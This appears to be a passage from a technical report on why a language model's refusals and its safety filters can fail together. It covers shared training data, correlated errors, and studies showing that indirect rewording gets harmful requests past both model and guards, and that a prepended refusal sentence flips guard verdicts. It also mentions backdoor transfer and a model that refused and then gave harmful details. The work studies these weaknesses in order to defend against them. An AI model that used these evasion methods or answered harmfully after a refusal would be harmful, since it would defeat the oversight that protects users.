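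Meta has documented the closest overlap between a filter's training data and the data that teaches a model to refuse. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that the early Llama Guard models were trained on Llama models' answers to prompts from hh-rlhf, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022 for training helpful and harmless assistants. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added examples in new languages for Llama Guard 3 and reused "the data collected for safety finetuning", so the filter was trained on some of the same data used to make Llama 3 safe.

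Other developers have built guards by pooling public collections and using a language model to annotate them, as *GLiGuard* (2026), *DT-Guard* (2026) and *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describe. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced one such collection, WildGuardTrain, which contains 86,759 items, each either a single prompt or a prompt with an answer.

| Guard | Training text | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
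| Llama Guard 3 | hh-rlhf prompts with Llama models' answers, Llama 3's safety fine-tuning data, newly collected examples | People and Llama 3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million requests and answers, many of them written by Qwen models | People, and votes among Qwen models |
| *GLiGuard* | WildGuardTrain | People, with GPT-4.1 adding types of harm and attack |
| *DT-Guard* | 1.9 million raw samples from six areas, including "alignment data" | Original labels compared with GLM-5.1's |
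| *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* | About 200,000 examples from existing datasets | Existing categories, with DeepSeek-R1 adding explanations and GPT-4o-mini checking them |

Checking one source of labels against another removes mistakes only where the two disagree. DT-Guard's developers kept a sample without further review if GLM-5.1 agreed with its original label. This is a sensible use of a limited review budget, but a request that both the original labeler and GLM-5.1 mislabeled in the same way enters the training set with the wrong label.

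Outsiders often can't tell how much a filter's training data overlaps with the data used for a model's refusal training. *X-Guard* (2025) notes that the developers of proprietary guard models have not fully disclosed their training data, and WildGuard's developers gave a similar lack of transparency as one reason for building their own dataset. Even when a guard's data is public, outsiders can't tell whether a particular model's developer also used it for refusal training unless the developer says so.

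One experiment suggests that the choice of training data has a large effect on what a guard misses. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports results for one guard design trained separately on three public datasets, using the same underlying Llama model each time. Each version did best on the test set from its own training dataset, as measured by F1, a score out of 100 that rewards catching harmful prompts and penalizes false alarms. On WildGuard's test, for example, the version trained on WildGuard's data scored 88.9 and the one trained on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations, scored 73.8. On ToxicChat's test, they scored 69.3 and 83.7 respectively. Guards with the same design and parent model can therefore have quite different weak spots. The scores don't show how many prompts two versions both missed,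 or whether the datasets' different policies matter more than their different kinds of text.

Meta's results for Llama 3 show how a gap in shared data might affect both layers. Testers found that the model was more likely to give harmful answers in languages with little text online, partly because it had too little safety fine-tuning data in them. Llama Guard 3's multilingual training drew on the same data. When the guard filtered both requests and answers, it cut harmful answers from the largest Llama 3 model by 86% in English but by only 51% in Thai. A gap in the shared data would produce this pattern, but Thai may also be harder for a small model.

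The same tests also show why a filter's average score can mislead. When Llama Guard 3 checked only answers, it missed about 7% of the harmful English answers in Meta's classification test but 25% of those that Llama 3 actually gave. Differences between the two tests could account for some of the gap. The rest would be error correlation, although the figures can't separate the effect of shared training from that of requests that would be hard for any pair of layers.

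### Filters from the protected model's family

Companies build guard models from their own language models, which saves them from training a guard to process language from scratch. Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Qwen3Guard starts from Qwen3, and Google's ShieldGemma starts from Gemma 2, as *GSPR* (2025) notes. If a company uses such a guard to protect a model from the same family, both may have learned from much of the same pretraining text. Both could then fail to recognize a harmful request that uses a slang term or technical name rare in that text, so the model would not refuse it and the filter would not block it.

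The model family can also supply the filter's training examples and labels. Models trained to be safe seldom write harmful answers, so the Qwen Team used models without that training, such as the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, to produce them. Several Qwen models then voted on which texts were unsafe, and the resulting labels had an F1 score above 90 when compared with human labels. Another Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, then corrected labeling errors. These steps remove mistakes that only one of the models makes. If all the Qwen models misjudge a certain kind of request, the mistake stays in the labels, and a Qwen chatbot protected by the filter may well misjudge the request too.

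A filter trained on the output of related models might acquire traits that no reader could find in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the owl.

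Subliminal learning is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models that differed in controlled ways and compared each student with students of a teacher that had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favored the teacher's animal more than any of the comparison students did, and in those cases the median increase in the probability of naming it was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models shared a design but had different starting weights and training data order, 19% did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two larger models from different families.

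The effect extends beyond favorite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions got better at counting letters, a skill the teacher had been specially trained in. The paper also reports that students can pick up backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger. But a student from another model family, Nvidia's Nemotron, barely improved at counting letters. It was correct 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher lacked the skill.

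Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the student's instructions at test time differed from those in training. Feng and colleagues dispute the explanation. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that transfer grew steadily stronger as the add-on got smaller. With the smallest, the student named the teacher's animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. Training all the weights could still transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also achieved this in a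 small model. So the effect isn't just a by-product of LoRA, though a developer who trains a guard differently may see little of it.

None of these experiments involved a guard model or a safety blind spot. The students also learned to reproduce the teacher's output, whereas a guard usually learns to label a text. Subliminal transfer therefore seems most plausible when a model related to the protected model supplies the labels, as with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. But in that case the guard can also learn the labeling model's mistakes directly from wrong labels, which is simpler and probably more important.

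### How alike models' mistakes are in general

Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who avoids shared ancestry by choosing another company's filter may still get shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random picks.

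Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement varied with the models' characteristics. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and having the same basic architecture with a further 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer was associated with only 2.2 points more. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree 13.5 points more than two average models, according to the estimates. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

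These percentages measure how often the models chose the same wrong answer when both failed. They don't measure how often both failed, which is the joint miss rate. Two safety layers that both miss a request always "agree" in this sense, even if their misses are independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer to what a developer of safety layers needs. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so CAPA asks how much more they agree than their accuracy would lead one to expect:

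CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues calculate observed agreement as how often the two models would match if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models as accurate as these would match if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers. CAPA is 0 when the models agree only as often as chance and 1 when they always agree.

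For example, two models that are always certain of their answers might each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

CAPA equals φ when two safety layers have equal miss rates and each harmful case is simply caught or missed by each layer. Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for models answering two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, not for safety layers. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had more similar errors, and this trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

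Question difficulty could make models' mistakes more similar as the models improve, even without common ancestry. Better models stop missing easy questions, so their remaining mistakes may fall on the same hard ones. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains much of the trend. Their analysis was preliminary and didn't identify the cause. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure ignores differences in how hard the questions are and how tempting the wrong answers are.

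Forecasting appears to give even higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

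Those correlations overstate how much the models' judgments have in common, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer about 50%, with small independent random variations, would both be about 50 percentage points too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. If half the events happen and the variations have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the correlation between their errors is about 0.96, even though their forecasts are unrelated. Values of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore can't be used in place of φ. Spiro also found that all three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", which is better evidence of a shared bias.

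More fundamentally, all three studies are indirect evidence about safety misses because they gave every model the same task, whereas a protected model answers or refuses a request and its filter classifies text. The model may recognize that a request is dangerous and still comply, so the two layers won't necessarily fail together just because they have the same knowledge. The studies also average over whole sets of questions, while joint misses come only from requests that the model answers. The models tested are much weaker than those of late 2026. If errors have kept growing more alike as models improve, a filter from another company may now add less diversity than these figures suggest.

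Measurements on actual safeguards show more directly whether they fail together, but not why. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that they did so only slightly more often than the difficulty of the cases would predict. This doesn't rule out a common cause, because a harm that every developer's policy omits counts as maximally difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, even if anyone looking for it would recognize it at once.

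## Wording that both layers take as the sign of harm

A model and its filter can also share a weakness that an audit of policies and labels would not reveal. If both recognize harm mainly by explicit wording, a request that only implies a harmful aim will tend to get past both. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this by measuring how well filters catch the requests that a model answers.

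Few evaluations measure how well a filter catches the harmful requests that the model wouldn't refuse. Developers usually score a filter on a whole set of harmful requests, including the many that the model would refuse anyway. Figures for a complete system don't isolate the filter's contribution either, because they add its blocks to the model's own refusals, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026).

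### The same request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used a language model to produce three versions of each. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version names it plainly, and the indirect version only implies it. All three ask for the same thing, which two language models checked for every request and two people checked for a sample of 100. The two people judged the request unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases. They usually picked out the indirect version but often confused the other two, so comparisons with the indirect wording are the most reliable.

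Karne tested Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, sampling eight replies to each version and counting a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording.

Karne tested whether indirect requests are simply milder, which would make the model right to answer them, by grading the replies against the original request instead of the softened one. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording, and for 297 of these (86%) two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer. The two human raters were stricter than the graders, and both rated nearly all of the 200 answers they reviewed as harmful.

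### What the filters caught

Karne tested seven filters. Four were guard models that read only the request: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. The other three read Gemma's activations. Two were trained probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set every filter to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

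The table gives the results for indirect wording, with 307 refused requests and 340 answered ones. Karne doesn't report φ, so the last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Filter | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Ratio | φ between filter and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
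| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Every filter caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered than of those it refused, and a filter can prevent harm only on the answered ones. The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, but its gap widened with direct wording, where it caught 78% of refused requests and 39% of answered ones. With blunt wording, all seven filters still showed a gap, but its size is very uncertain because Gemma answered only 12 of those requests.

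Qwen3Guard's row shows how these percentages become a joint miss rate. The counts below are again calculated from Karne's rounded percentages.

| | Qwen3Guard flagged | Qwen3Guard missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma refused | 169 | 138 | 307 |
| Gemma answered | 88 | 252 | 340 |
| Total | 257 | 390 | 647 |

Gemma itself missed 340 of the 647 requests (53%), and the guard missed 390 (60%). If their misses were independent, both would miss 32% of the requests. Both missed 252 (39%), which gives a φ of about 0.3.

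The joint miss rate is only about a fifth higher than independence predicts, because both layers miss more than half of these requests. If blunt, direct and indirect requests were equally common, the joint miss rate for Gemma and Qwen3Guard would be about 14% by Karne's figures, compared with about 5% under independence, and φ would rise to about 0.5. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect. Indirect requests are hard for both layers and blunt ones are easy for both, so mixing them makes difficulty vary more. Nobody knows the mix of wordings in real harmful traffic, so neither value of φ would apply directly to a deployed system.

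The ratio and φ also rank the filters differently. Llama Guard 3 has by far the highest ratio, but its φ is lower than the probes' because it also misses most of the refused requests. It still has the highest joint miss rate of the seven, at about 50%, while gpt-oss-safeguard has the lowest, at about 24%.

AUROC, a common summary score, doesn't show most of this. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. The linear probe had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.91 on the indirect requests, but at the 1% setting it caught only about a fifth of the requests that Gemma answered.

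Allowing more false alarms narrows the gap but doesn't close it. When Karne let the filters flag 10% of harmless prompts, each filter still caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. But WildGuard then missed only 39 of the 344 requests that softer wording had got past Gemma, down from 177 when it could flag only 1% of harmless prompts. A company that can send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them might accept the extra false alarms.

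Severity could also explain part of the gap, since Gemma might answer the milder requests while the guards flag the worse ones. Karne therefore split the results into eight categories of harm. With the four guards' results pooled, the ratio was above one in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can still vary within a category, but it is unlikely to explain a pattern that appears in all of them. *GLiGuard* reports the same weakness in its guard's misses, which include harm that a request expresses indirectly and without any explicit harm words.

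### Evidence about the cause

To find out why both layers miss the same requests, Karne measured how harmful each request appeared in the model's activations. Karne subtracted the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on known harmful ones to get a direction, then used each new request's position along that direction as its "harm reading". The unit is one standard deviation of the readings for ordinary harmless prompts.

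The harm reading for the 344 requests fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the softer one that Gemma answered. Among the indirectly worded requests, the reading averaged 3.1 for those refused and 1.2 for those answered. A similar measurement inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 for the same 344 requests. The two scales aren't comparable, but both readings fell even though the requests were still for the same thing.

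Karne then used half of the requests to calculate the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt wording. From the other half, Karne took the indirect requests that Gemma had answered and added this shift to the guard's activations for them, without changing their text. The guard flagged 26% of these requests before the change, 91% with half of the shift added, and all of them with the full shift. Random changes of the same size left the rate between 26% and 28%.

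Most of this effect doesn't seem to depend on the harm reading. After Karne removed the part of the shift that lay along the harm direction, the rest still raised the flag rate to 85%, while the harm reading hardly changed. A shift calculated entirely from harmless prompts in blunt and indirect wording raised the flag rate to 96%. So Qwen3Guard can flag a request merely because the request's activations resemble those of blunt text.

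This is good evidence about Qwen3Guard, the only model in which Karne changed activations. But the guard may also represent harm in directions other than the one removed, and Karne treats the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it. For Gemma, the experiment shows that softer wording lowers the harm reading and makes an answer more likely, but not that the lower reading is what makes an answer more likely.

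Sensitivity to wording may also be justified in some cases. A filter that receives only the request has less evidence of a harmful aim when the wording merely hints at one, and people with innocent aims write such requests too. Under a strict limit on false alarms, some of these misses may be unavoidable, though the retraining results below suggest that many can be prevented.

In a follow-up, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested activation-based filters on 15 open models. They conclude that Karne's account fits filters that read the activations at the end of the user's request. But filters that read the activations just before the reply mostly copied the model's own decision to refuse, so they would miss the same harmful requests as the model, whatever caused it to miss them.

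Mishra and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the harmful requests that models answered and about 80% of the ones they refused. These figures are less informative than Karne's because the team identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the guard's apparent misses were therefore harmless, because the model had in effect refused.

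### Why a second filter added little

If one filter misses an indirect request, another might catch it. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven filters, blocking a request if either filter flagged it, and counted how many of the 344 requests still got through.

The best single filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 requests through. Adding WildGuard cut this to 108, but the pair raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless prompts. When Karne adjusted gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms alone, it let 116 through. At the same false alarm rate, then, adding WildGuard blocked eight more requests. When Karne instead adjusted both filters so that together they flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, the pair let 163 through, ten more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Under this limit, no pair that blocked a request if either filter flagged it beat the best single filter, and all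 seven filters together let 184 through.

Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. But under the 1% limit on false alarms, the excess was never more than 23 requests. If WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had missed independently at those settings, 149 requests would have got through, only four fewer than with gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Most of the disappointing result therefore comes from the limit on false alarms. Two filters that share the limit must each use a stricter threshold for flagging requests, which increases the number they miss. Halving WildGuard's false-alarm limit from 1% to 0.5% raises its misses from 177 to 221.

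The small excess doesn't show that the filters' errors are nearly independent in general. All 344 requests had got past the model in a softened wording, usually the indirect one, so they vary less in difficulty than harmful requests as a whole. Across all three wordings, the filters' errors would probably overlap more.

How a system combines its filters also matters. Karne averaged each pair's scores and blocked a request when the average was high enough, so two moderate scores could together block a request. With WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, this reduced the number of requests getting through to 133 at the same 1% false-alarm rate. This was the only pair for which averaging beat the best single filter. Pairs that included Llama Guard 3 did worse with averaging because its weak scores made the average less reliable than the better filter's scores.

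### Training a guard to look past the wording

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different mixes of harmful and harmless requests to see whether it could learn to ignore how openly a request states its aim. The training used 450 of the 647 harmful requests and left 197 for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that Qwen3Guard flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

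The first results column below covers those 105 requests. The next two show false alarms on harmless requests that are worded indirectly and on those that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The last shows the average share caught across 24 harmful test sets not used in training.

| Training mix | Answered requests caught | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words | Caught on other test sets |
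|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
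| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary harmless prompts, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Both in three wordings, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on the harmful requests as first written helped somewhat, but it also made the guard treat words like "kill" as signs of harm, because they appeared only in the harmful training examples. The false-alarm rate on harmless requests with alarming words rose from 0.4% to nearly 14%.

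Training the guard on each harmful request in all three wordings raised the share of answered requests it caught to 98%. But most of the indirect text in its training data was now harmful, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. It flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Karne then rewrote the harmless training prompts in all three wordings too, so that no wording was tied to one label. These false alarms fell to about 1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered requests. On the test requests in indirect wording, the joint miss rate with Gemma fell from about 41% with the original guard to about 6%.

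Adding hard negatives, the usual remedy for the remaining false alarms, backfired. Hard negatives are harmless examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a test set for models that refuse too much. Many of them approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as do harmful requests presented with a persuasive argument, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe. On one group of test sets of such persuasive requests, the original guard caught 8%, and the guard trained on both kinds of request in three wordings caught 36%. With the hard negatives added, the figure fell to 4%.

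This damage appeared only on the outside test sets. On Karne's own held-out requests, the guard with hard negatives caught 91%, slightly more than before. The hard negatives did much more harm without the three wordings to counter them. The guard then caught only 4% of the answered requests and none of the persuasive ones.

The last mix treated alarming words the same way as indirect wording. Karne added 450 harmless requests that contained such words, each in three wordings, and penalized the guard for departing from the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. The false-alarm rate for alarming words fell by half, to 4.8%, but the share of persuasive requests caught also fell, from 36% to 23%. The ordinary harmless prompts had to stay in the mix. When Karne replaced them entirely with the new requests, the guard gave some everyday prompts very high harm scores, so the threshold had to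 rise, and the guard then caught only 40% of the answered requests.

The gains on Karne's own test requests may overstate what a company could expect. The same language model rewrote the training and test requests, so the guard could have learned that model's style as well as indirectness. Rewriting both harmless and harmful requests protects against the simplest version of this problem. The other test sets give a more cautious estimate. For the two mixes in the table that had both kinds of request in three wordings and no hard negatives from OR-Bench, the share caught rose from 44% to 55% and 52%. Karne repeated the main steps with Llama Guard 3 and found the same pattern, but with more false alarms. When trained on both kinds of request in three wordings, that guard flagged 30% of harmless requests with alarming words.

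### How far the results extend

Most of the study used one target model, but Karne repeated the basic comparison for the four guards with Qwen3-32B. That model answered 482 of the indirect requests, and the ratios ranged from 1.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 3.4 for Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard's ratio was 1.4 with Qwen3-32B and 2.1 with Gemma, so using a filter from the protected model's own family didn't visibly increase the overlap. But the other three guards' ratios were also lower with Qwen3-32B, probably in part because it answered many more requests, so the comparison can't rule out a family effect.

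Every request was a single message in English. Both target models are much smaller than the leading commercial models of late 2026, and Gemma ran with its reasoning turned off and without a system prompt. The language model refused to rewrite 29 requests, mostly about biology, so Karne's results provide little evidence about that subject, where developers rely heavily on filters. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less stable than the others because between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

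Karne did not test any filter that read the model's answer. An indirect request can still lead to a plainly harmful answer, which an output filter could examine. The overlap in Karne's tables therefore applies only to filters that judge a request before the model replies. A system that also checks the reply might catch many of the requests that got through.

### Refusals as a sign of safety

Output filters can rely on a misleading cue of their own. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that many guard models treat the language of refusal in a response as evidence that the response is harmless. (This is a different group from the Feng and colleagues who studied subliminal learning.)

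The likely source is the training data. In WildGuardMix, none of the 10,651 responses that refuse a harmful request are labeled harmful. In GR-Train, another dataset, 114 of 19,750 such refusals are. Feng and colleagues explain that developers often collect harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without that training. A guard can then score well in training by looking for an apology, even though a response can refuse in one sentence and give the harmful help in the next.

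To test this, the team took 282 harmful responses and added a stock refusal sentence to the start of each, leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences on nine guards, then repeated the test with three control sentences that expressed no refusal. The table shows the share of harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

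| Guard | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | 4.9% | 3.6% |

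WildGuard had initially classified only 67% of these responses as harmful, so adding a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct classifications. For the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the refusal sentences lowered detection by only about two percentage points more than the controls did.

The two Nemotron guards, which hardly reacted to refusals, were trained on the Aegis2 dataset or data derived from it. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. This fits the training-data explanation, and so does the large effect on WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which were trained on the two audited datasets. But the guards also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues didn't train the same guard on both kinds of data to isolate the cause.

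Other tests also found large differences between guards. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed a refusal before unchanged harmful replies and had eight automatic judges assess them. The added refusal overturned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's, but only 0.3% of those from a smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is less than that guard's normal variation between runs. Stricter instructions to grade only the harmful content and ignore the tone reduced GPT-4o-mini's figure to 1.7%, so a better prompt can remove most of this weakness in an LLM judge.

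The problem is older than these guards. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models to compare a response with a copy of itself that began with an apology. Most judged the apologetic copy safer, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. One model, Command R, tended to prefer the response without the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the same explanation, that apologies usually accompany safe responses in the data.

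Such a filter would be weakest where the model's own training had only partly worked. In many of its failures, Fable 5.1 refused and then gave related practical details. If the filter classifies a response as safe because it contains a refusal, the part of the training that worked helps those details get through. No one has measured how often this happens in a deployed system. Feng and colleagues inserted the refusals themselves, so their percentages can't supply a value of φ.

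They did find a repair that doesn't require retraining the guard. In seven of the guards, they identified the internal components most responsible for the reaction to refusals and switched them off. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they examined. The average share of harmful responses that a refusal sentence could get past the guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards' average accuracy on unaltered responses hardly changed, and the five guards that also label refusals could still recognize genuine ones. The repair worked least well on the smaller GuardReasoner, where 11.7% of harmful responses could still get through.

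## Filters that read the model or help to train it

Developers also link filters to models deliberately, in addition to the unintended links created by shared data and shared cues. An activation probe is a filter whose only input is the internal state of the model it protects. Developers can also use a filter's verdicts as feedback when training the model. Either practice can make the whole system safer, but it can also make a request that gets past the model more likely to get past the filter.

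### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is linear. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the protected model computes a long list of numbers, x. The probe turns that list into an estimated probability of harm:

p(harm) = σ(w · x + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight in w, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95 and −3 becomes about 0.05. Training on labeled examples adjusts only w and b, not the model. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a text's activations lie along it. Karne's harm reading was the same sort of measurement.

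A probe takes very little computation to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small, separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

A probe that can stop an answer partway through has to score every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and a probe trained to score those openings as harmful would learn the wrong thing. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it wasn't penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

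A probe can find only the harm that the model's activations distinguish, however well a developer trains the probe. If the model processes a harmful request exactly as it processes a harmless one, the probe gives both the same score.

### Failing to register harm and answering anyway

A trained-in constraint can therefore fail in two ways. Sometimes the model's activations don't mark a harmful request as harmful, so the model answers it, and a probe reading the same activations tends to miss it too. At other times the activations do mark the request as harmful but the model answers anyway, and the probe then has a good chance of catching it.

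Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that models sometimes represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. They found one direction in the activations that corresponds to harmfulness and another to refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

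To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, the team shifted a model's activations for harmless instructions along each one and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. Shifting along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is harder to interpret because refusals also often begin with "No", as a reader objected in a comment on the team's LessWrong summary, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The team agreed that the refusal direction may do little more than make refusal words more likely. The first result doesn't have this problem, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal.

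What a probe learns also depends on which token's activations it reads. Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's instruction. A few tokens later, after the formatting that separates the instruction from the reply, activations grouped requests by whether the model was about to refuse. A probe trained at this later position would mostly learn to predict refusals, which fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that filters reading just before the reply copied the model's refusals.

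The team's own filter, Latent Guard, reads the earlier position. It caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion when tested with the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. In Karne's tests, Latent Guard and two trained probes caught less than a quarter of the indirectly worded requests that Gemma answered. The tests used different models and requests, and Karne allowed very few false alarms. But indirect wording also lowers the harm reading itself, so the model probably never registered many of these requests as harmful.

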